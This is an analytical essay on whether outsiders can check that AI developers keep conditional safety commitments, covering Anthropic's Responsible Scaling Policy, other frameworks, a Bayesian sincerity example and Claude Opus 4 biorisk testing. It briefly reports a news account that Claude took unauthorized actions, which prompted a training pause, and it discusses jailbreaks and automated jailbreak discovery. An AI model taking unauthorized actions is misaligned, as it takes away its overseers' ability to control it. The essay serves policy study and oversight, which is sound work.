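# Whether outsiders can tell if AI developers will keep, and have kept, their conditional promises to pause or add safeguards

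## What a conditional safety commitment consists of

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most of the leading developers have also published promises to add protections, hold back a model's release or stop training it if tests show that it has reached a stated level of capability. The companies wrote these promises themselves, at first without any legal duty to do so, and they usually run the tests as well. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell in advance whether a developer will keep its promise, and to tell afterwards whether it did.

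Such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment. In the general form that Karnofsky (2024) gave in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer must have a matching set of protections Y ready once a model has some capability X, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The "if" is the commitment's trigger. Most triggers concern what a model can do, and these are called capability thresholds. The "then" usually consists of safeguards, which are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. Part of the appeal is political, because someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can both sign. The sceptic expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

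In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious actor well enough that the actor has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes the actor as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and says a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both precautions are needed because users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot manage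 both should not deploy the model or even store it, which Karnofsky thought would likely mean pausing development once warning signs appeared.

Nobody can test for this capability directly, because the ideal experiment would tell novices to build and release a real weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group. Developers mostly run much easier tests, such as question sets in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the trigger, but a good score doesn't show whether a model is near it. Karnofsky therefore allowed the promised action to begin when tests indicate that a model is near the capability, before they clearly show that the model has it. A trigger set lower in this way is called an early-warning threshold.

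### One commitment, part by part

Karnofsky wrote his example without the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's own text. A real commitment has more parts, and it matters who controls each of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contains a commitment detailed enough to examine part by part. The policy is the safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and promised responses.

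Anthropic's counterpart to Karnofsky's trigger was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy such weapons. An appendix specified that the test was how much further an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded in a note that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would call for stronger protections, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Outsiders could therefore read the definition but not the list that gave it practical content.

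Other developers set their thresholds differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the texts side by side, and OpenAI's equivalent threshold measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. An earlier baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because help that newer tools already provide also counts toward the model's total. In principle, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, even if both companies read their own rules correctly.

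The test had two stages. First, Anthropic would check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic would run a full assessment only if the model met that standard or if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, chose to order one. In the full assessment, staff had to map the likely routes to catastrophe, run experiments and forecast informally how much better the model might soon do. They also had to make a serious attempt at elicitation (bringing out the most a model can do) by testing versions without safety training, using tools a realistic attacker could get. Anthropic designed and ran both stages, and would include findings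 from outside evaluators "when available".

Anthropic promised to treat the model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show from the test results that the model was sufficiently far below it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that determination and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a deployment. Anthropic describes the Trust as external and consults it on changes to the policy. Because of this cautious rule, outsiders cannot infer from new safeguards that a model has the dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

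Anthropic promised to meet its "ASL-3" standards (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels). The deployment standard required protections robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and the security standard required strong protection against theft of the model weights by most non-state attackers. Neither standard had a fixed pass mark. For red-teaming, in which experts try to break the protections, Anthropic said it was not specifying the hours, the level of access or the criteria for passing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again decided whether the company had done enough.

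The policy also had exceptions. If the full safeguards were late, the same two officials could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker to put in place. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, either of them could decide what it meant. The largest exception, in a footnote, was that Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses of roughly this kind, reasoning that a careful company should not have to stop while a careless one overtakes it. But Anthropic itself would decide whether the exception applied.

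Amendments went through the same offices. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board would approve it in consultation with the Trust, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company's governance. Anthropic promised to publish the new text before it took effect and to log the differences.

As for the announcement, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports, without the sensitive details, whenever it deployed a model. For a model it did not deploy publicly, it expected to share evaluation details with a US government entity instead. A model used only inside the company could therefore cross the threshold without the public knowing. About once a year, an outside firm would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were correct.

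Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) reorganises much of this, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer keep most of the control. They still make the final determination on risk and propose amendments to the policy. The Trust can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also now commits to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain kinds of risk that are significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public.

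Anthropic has published enough text to analyze in this way. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers recent frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scores twelve developers and concludes that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. Critics have less to quote when a developer leaves part of its commitment unwritten, but that is not evidence that the developer behaves better.

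### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI, a research centre, counts it as the first company to publish such a policy (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The design followed work by METR, then called ARC Evals, and the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

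Governments then spread the practice. According to the UK government, 16 companies agreed to a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text is thus an if-then commitment in which each company sets the "if" condition itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

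Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve developers with a framework in September 2026. Not all twelve frameworks are if-then commitments in the strict sense, because METR found capability thresholds in only nine.

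California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to maintain a framework and, as Zhu notes, give the EU's AI Office each update.

### Adding safeguards, delaying, stopping and withdrawing

These documents are mostly promises to add safeguards, though people often call them promises to pause. A developer can add safeguards while it continues to train and sell models. All twelve frameworks in METR's count include such safeguards at deployment.

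A promise to delay release until safeguards are ready affects the release date only if the safeguards are late. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If the safeguards are ready by the planned release date, OpenAI keeps this promise while following the same release schedule it would have followed without it.

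Developers give up more by stopping training, and they tend to tie it to a higher or narrower condition. At its "High" level, OpenAI requires appropriate security controls while it develops a model. Only at its top level, "Critical", must its safeguards also sufficiently minimise the associated risks during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have paused training only if the new model was at least as capable as one that already needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Missing protections against misuse would not have stopped a training run. The wording can also let a developer keep its promise without stopping anything. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, provided that if a model reached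 the evaluation thresholds too early, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

Withdrawal applies to a model that customers already use. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if interim measures failed, it would take the model out of service and replace it with one below the threshold. If the failure concerned security, it would delete the weights. It added that such steps "should rarely be necessary". METR's list of common elements does not include withdrawal.

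METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These counts are as of December 2025, and Anthropic has since given up its unconditional promise to pause.

### Four questions for an outsider

The developer controls nearly every part of a commitment, so an outsider checking one has to answer four questions. Before a model reaches the trigger, what can anyone know about whether the developer is able and willing to act? Did a model reach the trigger, given that the developer chose the test and read the result? Has the wording of the trigger or the promise changed since the commitment was made? Did the developer do what it promised, in the form and at the time it promised?

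## What can be known about a promise before its trigger is reached

Suppose two developers publish the same if-then commitment. One of them will add the safeguards or stop training when a model reaches the threshold, even if that turns out to be expensive. The other will look for a way out. Until then the commitment requires little of either company beyond running tests, so both go on training and selling models, and both report that no model has crossed the threshold. An outsider who tries to tell them apart runs into a short argument:

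1. Until a model reaches the trigger, sincere and insincere developers behave alike.
2. Outsiders can see how a developer behaves but not what it intends.
3. An uneventful record therefore does not tell outsiders whether a developer is sincere.

A sincere developer here means one that would keep its promise once the trigger was reached. A company can mean what its policy says and still give way three years later, when it has new investors and closer competitors. Even its managers may not know what they would do. If the argument is right, neither the company nor its critics can cite the years before the trigger is reached as evidence of good or bad faith.

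These commitments were easy for sceptics to sign because they had to give up almost nothing to do so. The same is true of an insincere developer, so a signature alone is weak evidence that a developer will keep its promise.

### What outsiders can see and what they can prove

In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, something is observable if the parties can see it themselves, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party such as a court. A restaurant owner may know that the chef has stopped trying but be unable to prove it to a judge. The owner can still decline to renew the chef's contract, so the chef's promise to cook with care has some force even though no court will enforce it.

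The public often can't observe whether a model met the condition in an if-then commitment, let alone prove it. Employees who run the tests can observe this, but confidentiality usually keeps them from sharing the results. Anthropic now promises to show at least 200 employees the unredacted version of each risk report, its periodic assessment of the risks from its models. More people could therefore notice a broken promise, but the public still gets no proof. Events the public can easily observe, such as a late release, are ambiguous because a company may delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

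Proof matters most to anyone who wants to penalise a developer. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

*Signaling With Commitment (2023)*, a paper in economic theory, models a sender who fixes a strategy before learning the facts. A developer does much the same when it promises to act on the result of a test it has not yet run. The model assumes that the sender can commit, and the paper mentions contracts, reputation and the design of institutions among the possible sources of that ability. A contract works only if someone can verify a breach, and reputation works only if someone can at least observe one. Where outsiders can do neither, commitment depends mostly on institutions inside the company, meaning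 people who know the facts and have the power to insist that the promise be kept. Anthropic has a limited arrangement of this kind. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its own risks with those from other developers' models.

### The comparison with no-first-use pledges

Nuclear strategists have faced a similar problem for decades. China declared in 1964, after its first nuclear test, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Peacetime doesn't test this pledge, because a state would refrain from using nuclear weapons whether or not it meant what it said. China's long record of non-use is little evidence that it would keep the pledge, because the United States has never made one and hasn't used a nuclear weapon since 1945 either.

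Analysts therefore look at how a state builds and deploys its forces. A state that only means to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack, and it can store its warheads apart from its missiles. A state that plans to strike first has more use for missiles that are ready to launch and accurate enough to destroy an opponent's silos. Satellites can detect some of these differences. Western analysts long gave China's pledge some credence, partly because they believed China kept most of its warheads in storage, but many have become less confident as China has built hundreds of new silos. NATO governments largely discounted the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge because of how Soviet forces were armed and trained, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

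This evidence is limited, since a state can mount stored warheads on its missiles in a crisis. It is still useful because the two plans call for different forces, and building the wrong ones for show would be expensive. The equivalent in AI would be preparations that a developer would make if it expected to keep its promise and would probably skip if it didn't. These are harder for outsiders to observe than nuclear forces, because a satellite can photograph silos without the owner's permission, while most of a developer's preparations happen inside the company and outsiders mainly learn what it publishes.

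### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such preparations could matter. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking it 50% likely that a developer is sincere. After seeing some piece of evidence, the outsider should revise this to

P(sincere | evidence) = P(evidence | sincere) ÷ [P(evidence | sincere) + P(evidence | insincere)]

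The formula is this simple only because the starting estimate is 50%. If sincere and insincere developers are equally likely to produce the evidence, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the estimate stays at 50%. This is the numerical version of the argument from identical behaviour, and it holds however many years pass without the trigger being reached.

But sincere and insincere developers aren't always equally likely to go a year without announcing that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of the developer's models crosses it this year. A sincere developer always announces a crossing. An insincere developer, which has a reason to report a low measurement, announces only about one crossing in six, so the chance that it announces one this year is 5%. The chance of no announcement is then 70% if the developer is sincere and 95% if it isn't.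 A year with no announcement therefore lowers the estimated probability that the developer is sincere from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%.

So silence can count against a developer, even though a sincere developer would also be silent in most years. If the same odds apply independently each year, five silent years lower the estimated chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to about 18%. How much silence matters depends on how likely a crossing was. If the yearly chance of a crossing is 5% instead of 30%, and an insincere developer still discloses one in six crossings, a silent year lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49%. Silence therefore barely counts against a company whose models are far behind the frontier, but a long silence from a company at the frontier should worry people more.

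An announcement would raise the estimate to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. That figure assumes that owning up hurts the developer. If the safeguards are already in place and the announcement brings good publicity, an insincere developer will make the announcement more often, and it will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

Now suppose the outsider sees the developer build costly safeguards well before it needs them, and that a sincere developer would do this with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.3. Seeing the safeguards raises the estimated chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. A silent year after that would lower it to about 66%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent for each kind of developer.

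This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. An insincere developer may have its own reasons to build safeguards, such as customer demand or the risk that competitors will steal its models. If it would build them with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, seeing them raises the estimate only to 53%. Even a very expensive safeguard is weak evidence if almost every developer would have bought it anyway.

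### Why preparation might differ

There is some reason to doubt that sincere and insincere developers behave identically before the trigger is reached. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says that in his experience, writing an if-then policy leads a developer to hire people and spend money on security and safety work that would not otherwise happen. He suggests that leaders without such a policy can see safety work as pleasant but unrelated to the product, but that having one may make them realise that unfinished safeguards could one day delay the next model. This reason applies only to leaders who expect the policy to bind them, so early spending might separate sincere developers from insincere ones.

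Painter's organisation advises developers on these policies, so he has seen more of this than most people, but he also has some stake in the policies working. He doesn't give a count of how often it happens. One person told him that a company with about 30 employees might have to halt its research and move everyone onto security to meet the stricter requirements. Missing preparations would therefore be weaker evidence of a small company's intentions than of a large one's.

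Signalling theory supports looking at costs. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that it is hard to reveal private information credibly to people who know one has reasons to misrepresent it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI in 2023. In its terms, a public commitment "ties hands", because the sender is penalised only if it backs down. A developer can also sink costs at the start, such as by building test facilities, or take on instalment costs that it pays later, such as those of continued verification. Other costs are reducible, which means the developer pays up front but may earn the money back, for example on research into models that are easier to interpret.

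A published safety framework commits a developer mostly by exposing it to consequences if it backs down. These might be embarrassment, lost staff or a fine, but they follow only if somebody notices. When outsiders can't see whether a model has crossed a threshold, an insincere developer can expect few consequences, so it has little reason not to publish a framework too. A safeguard that already exists is different because the developer has spent the money whether or not anyone catches it in a breach.

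*Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI against them. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make the promise difficult or impossible to break later. An equivalent for an AI developer might be to give an outside body the power to block a release. Anthropic has not done this, since two of its own officials normally make the decision.

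### What the wording of a framework shows

The wording of a promise is the easiest evidence to collect, because developers publish their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the twelve's best score on each criterion would reach 54%.

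One criterion was whether a company's framework included a policy to pause development if the required safeguards could not be achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%. G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic scored 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver 10%, and Cohere zero.

The four companies that scored 50% had promised quite different things. Meta's promise to stop development covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so a model that merely matches what others already offer might not count. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its "Critical" level doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". This scored the same as Meta's promise, which is a little surprising and shows how much the scores depend on judgement.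 Anthropic scored 50% for a promise in version 2.2 of its policy, and that promise is no longer in force.

SaferAI acknowledges limits in its ratings. It took the frameworks at face value, so a company could score well with a detailed document that it ignored, or badly with a thin document despite careful internal practices. As an example of poor follow-through, SaferAI cites xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also checked whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was any good, so a developer could earn credit for a clearly defined threshold that was too high to catch anything dangerous.

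On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered to be at the frontier. These companies may have ideas that the others should copy, but the researchers also suggest that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious documents easier to publish. A developer whose models are far from a threshold can promise to stop there without expecting to lose any training time. The scores are probably best read as a measure of how easily outsiders could catch a developer breaking its word, and are weak evidence of how likely it is to do so.

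Some kinds of wording may still put an insincere developer at a disadvantage. A numerical rule is harder to reinterpret conveniently later, so a company that plans to evade its promise has a reason not to write one. OpenAI has a numerical rule for AI that improves itself. A model crosses the threshold if it enables a full model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

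Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In its worked example, computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, so a doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the doubling. Outsiders don't have the measurements used in this calculation and have no say in the judgement about automation, so Anthropic keeps some discretion, though less than it would have without a numerical threshold.

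Such rules are rare. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and none scored above 25%. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

Rehearsals would be better evidence than any of this. A company that has practised stopping a training run knows who can give the order and how long it takes, and it has already accepted some disruption. NVIDIA's framework commits the company to "regular safety drills" that stress-test its emergency plans, and this commitment earned it the highest score for procedures in case of incidents. But that is also only a promise, and outsiders would learn more from a dated account of an actual drill, including what went wrong.

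### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has published something closer to a record of preparation. Since February 2026, its policy has required it to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy work. Anthropic logs each change to the list and moves finished or abandoned goals to an archive, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026). Employees, the board and the Trust see the whole Roadmap, and the public sees a redacted version.

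Unlike a promise tied to a threshold, a goal with a date comes due whether or not the models become dangerous. Several of the goals in Anthropic's current policy also make up its planned response to one trigger, AI that can automate research. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach that point as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of the goals by then. Outsiders can therefore observe part of the promised response before anyone knows whether the trigger has been reached.

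| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun, logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on retaining customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared fulfilled as of 8 July |
| List and cost the parts of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
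| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |
| Match outside hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
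| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The best result for Anthropic concerns jailbreaks. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it aimed to match all of these participants with an internal method. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026. The comparison covered 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

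Anthropic finished a real safeguard tool almost three months early, though it had given itself only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. But Anthropic graded the result itself. The goal mentioned both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic describes used only its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic said in October that it planned to publish a fuller account, which would let outsiders judge the comparison themselves.

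Anthropic had less success with its goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, to review a sample of its training data for inconsistencies with it, and to assess the behaviour of its models. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models are aligned, probably by testing whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned. It retired the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the target date.

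Anthropic says, fairly candidly, how much of the goal it met. It kept the Constitution current and used interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in all recent assessments, which was the part it had been less sure of. It reviewed training data at first, but stopped doing so routinely because the reviews found nothing that other checks had missed. It red-teamed its alignment arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". By the company's own description, it fell short on at least one part of the goal, although the archive lists the goal as "retired" rather than "missed".

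The retirement also left the Roadmap, as of 19 October, with no dated alignment goal, only a plan to keep updating the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant deployments. Yet Anthropic still listed systematic alignment audits among the things it expected to have in place before its models could automate research. The long list of security improvements is due in July 2027, some months after the earliest date Anthropic thinks its models could do so.

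The history of the secure research environment is more mixed. Anthropic wanted to see how it would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. In May, ten days before the deadline, it postponed the first phase by four and a half months and moved the staff and money to its broader security work. It also wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tested how much they slowed people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical controls.

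Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it can't achieve it. In this case its stated reason was that other work would do more for safety. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a company that was behind schedule could give the same reason.

Some of the goals were also easy to meet. After the report on data retention, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. Another goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. Meeting a goal like this shows that a company keeps track of its deadlines, which is useful to know, but not that it will make sacrifices.

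Even so, outsiders can check the Roadmap in a way they can't check a framework, by comparing its target dates over time. In June, Anthropic listed 15 September as the deadline for the first phase of the secure environment. In July it changed this to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. The May log entry, which was already on the June page, gave 30 September, which supports that explanation over a quiet extension. The three goals still open in October had the same target dates as in June.

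Anthropic writes that the goals in its Roadmap are "not hard commitments". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complained about this and added that the policy's remaining commitments weren't really commitments either. He saw nothing in the Roadmap likely to bind Anthropic in an important way, given that the company generally cares about the safety of its models as it understands the risks.

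If the aim is to constrain Anthropic, he is probably right. But a goal that constrains no one can still be informative if a sincere developer is more likely than an insincere one to set it and meet it. The bigger problem his point raises is that Anthropic may have chosen goals it would have pursued anyway. Meeting them would then show what the company does when safety work fits its plans, rather than what it would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a major release.

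Early work on safeguards is good evidence that a developer will keep a promise to add them, partly because it makes the promise easier to keep. It is much weaker evidence that the developer will keep a promise to pause, which matters only when the safeguards are not ready. A well-prepared developer faces that situation less often, so outsiders have fewer chances to see whether it pauses or continues without them.

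Anthropic has published its goals, their dates and its own shortfalls, which exposes it to criticism. If sincere developers are more likely to publish such lists, outsiders should think a developer that hasn't published one is slightly less likely to keep its promises.

### Smaller triggers and costs already paid

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics (2023)* suggests that judging an organisation's trustworthiness from other evidence, including signals from its ordinary conduct, may be more useful than asking how to make its commitments credible. One such signal is how a developer behaves when a smaller promise falls due. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is a poor sign. Publishing test results is far easier than stopping a training run, so a company that doesn't keep a promise to publish gives people a reason to doubt its promise to stop.

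Anthropic has faced something closer to a real test. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company paused some of its training at the start of September, having earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. This is evidence that Anthropic can interrupt training and is sometimes willing to. But a partial pause is easier to bear than a full one, so it gives only a rough idea of what the company would do at a major threshold.

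Costs that a developer has already paid are harder to fake, at least in principle. In CSET's example, Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET thought this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, because the company gave up possible revenue. But outsiders can't tell how much revenue it gave up, and a young company may have other reasons to release a product late.

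The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model. The company announced the delay in November 2026 and may extend it in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors reward a delay, an insincere developer also has a reason to announce one.

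## What it means for a capability threshold to be crossed

Sooner or later a developer has to report whether a model has reached a threshold. People then say that the model "crossed" it or didn't, but that word can stand for any of four claims:

1. The model has the dangerous capability.
2. The model's score on a test passed some line.
3. The developer cannot rule out that the model has the capability.
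4. The developer has decided to act as if the model has it.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A model can have an ability that a poor test misses, or do well on a test that is far easier than the real task. A developer can also add safeguards to a model it believes is harmless, perhaps for practice.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it claimed only that it couldn't rule the capability out. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them anyway, and said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Summarizing this as "Claude can now help build bioweapons" would overstate what Anthropic claimed.

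### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

The CBRN-3 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biological ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic said it relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for radiological and nuclear risks. That agency shares only high-level results with the company, so even the developer had to trust another organization's findings for part of the threshold.

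In the test closest to the threshold's wording, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control group's and got an "uplift" of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

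Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the uplift was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it was 5 or more. On this test alone, Opus 4's risk was acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out. That seems reasonable, because Anthropic gave both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of 2.8.

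The upper line, a fivefold uplift, may have been impossible to reach. Epoch AI noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores. If plans couldn't score above 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift in this trial. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Outsiders can do this arithmetic, but they can't rescore the plans, because Anthropic published neither the plans nor the rubric.

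The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning experiment | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as for task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
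| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the two lines on the other. On the knowledge questions it did slightly worse than two older Claude models, though Anthropic thought human marking made this test unreliable. After questioning the models for three days, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant's plan in the planning experiment also contained a critical failure. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results, so it had to weigh them, and it concluded that it could not rule the capability out.

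Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Sonnet 4 and released it under the lower ASL-2 standard. Yet Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, high enough that Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. Its uplift figure came from an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect the results to change its decision. That decision may well have been right, since Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But a stricter reader of the same results could have asked for ASL-3 protections on both models.

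### Choices that move a score

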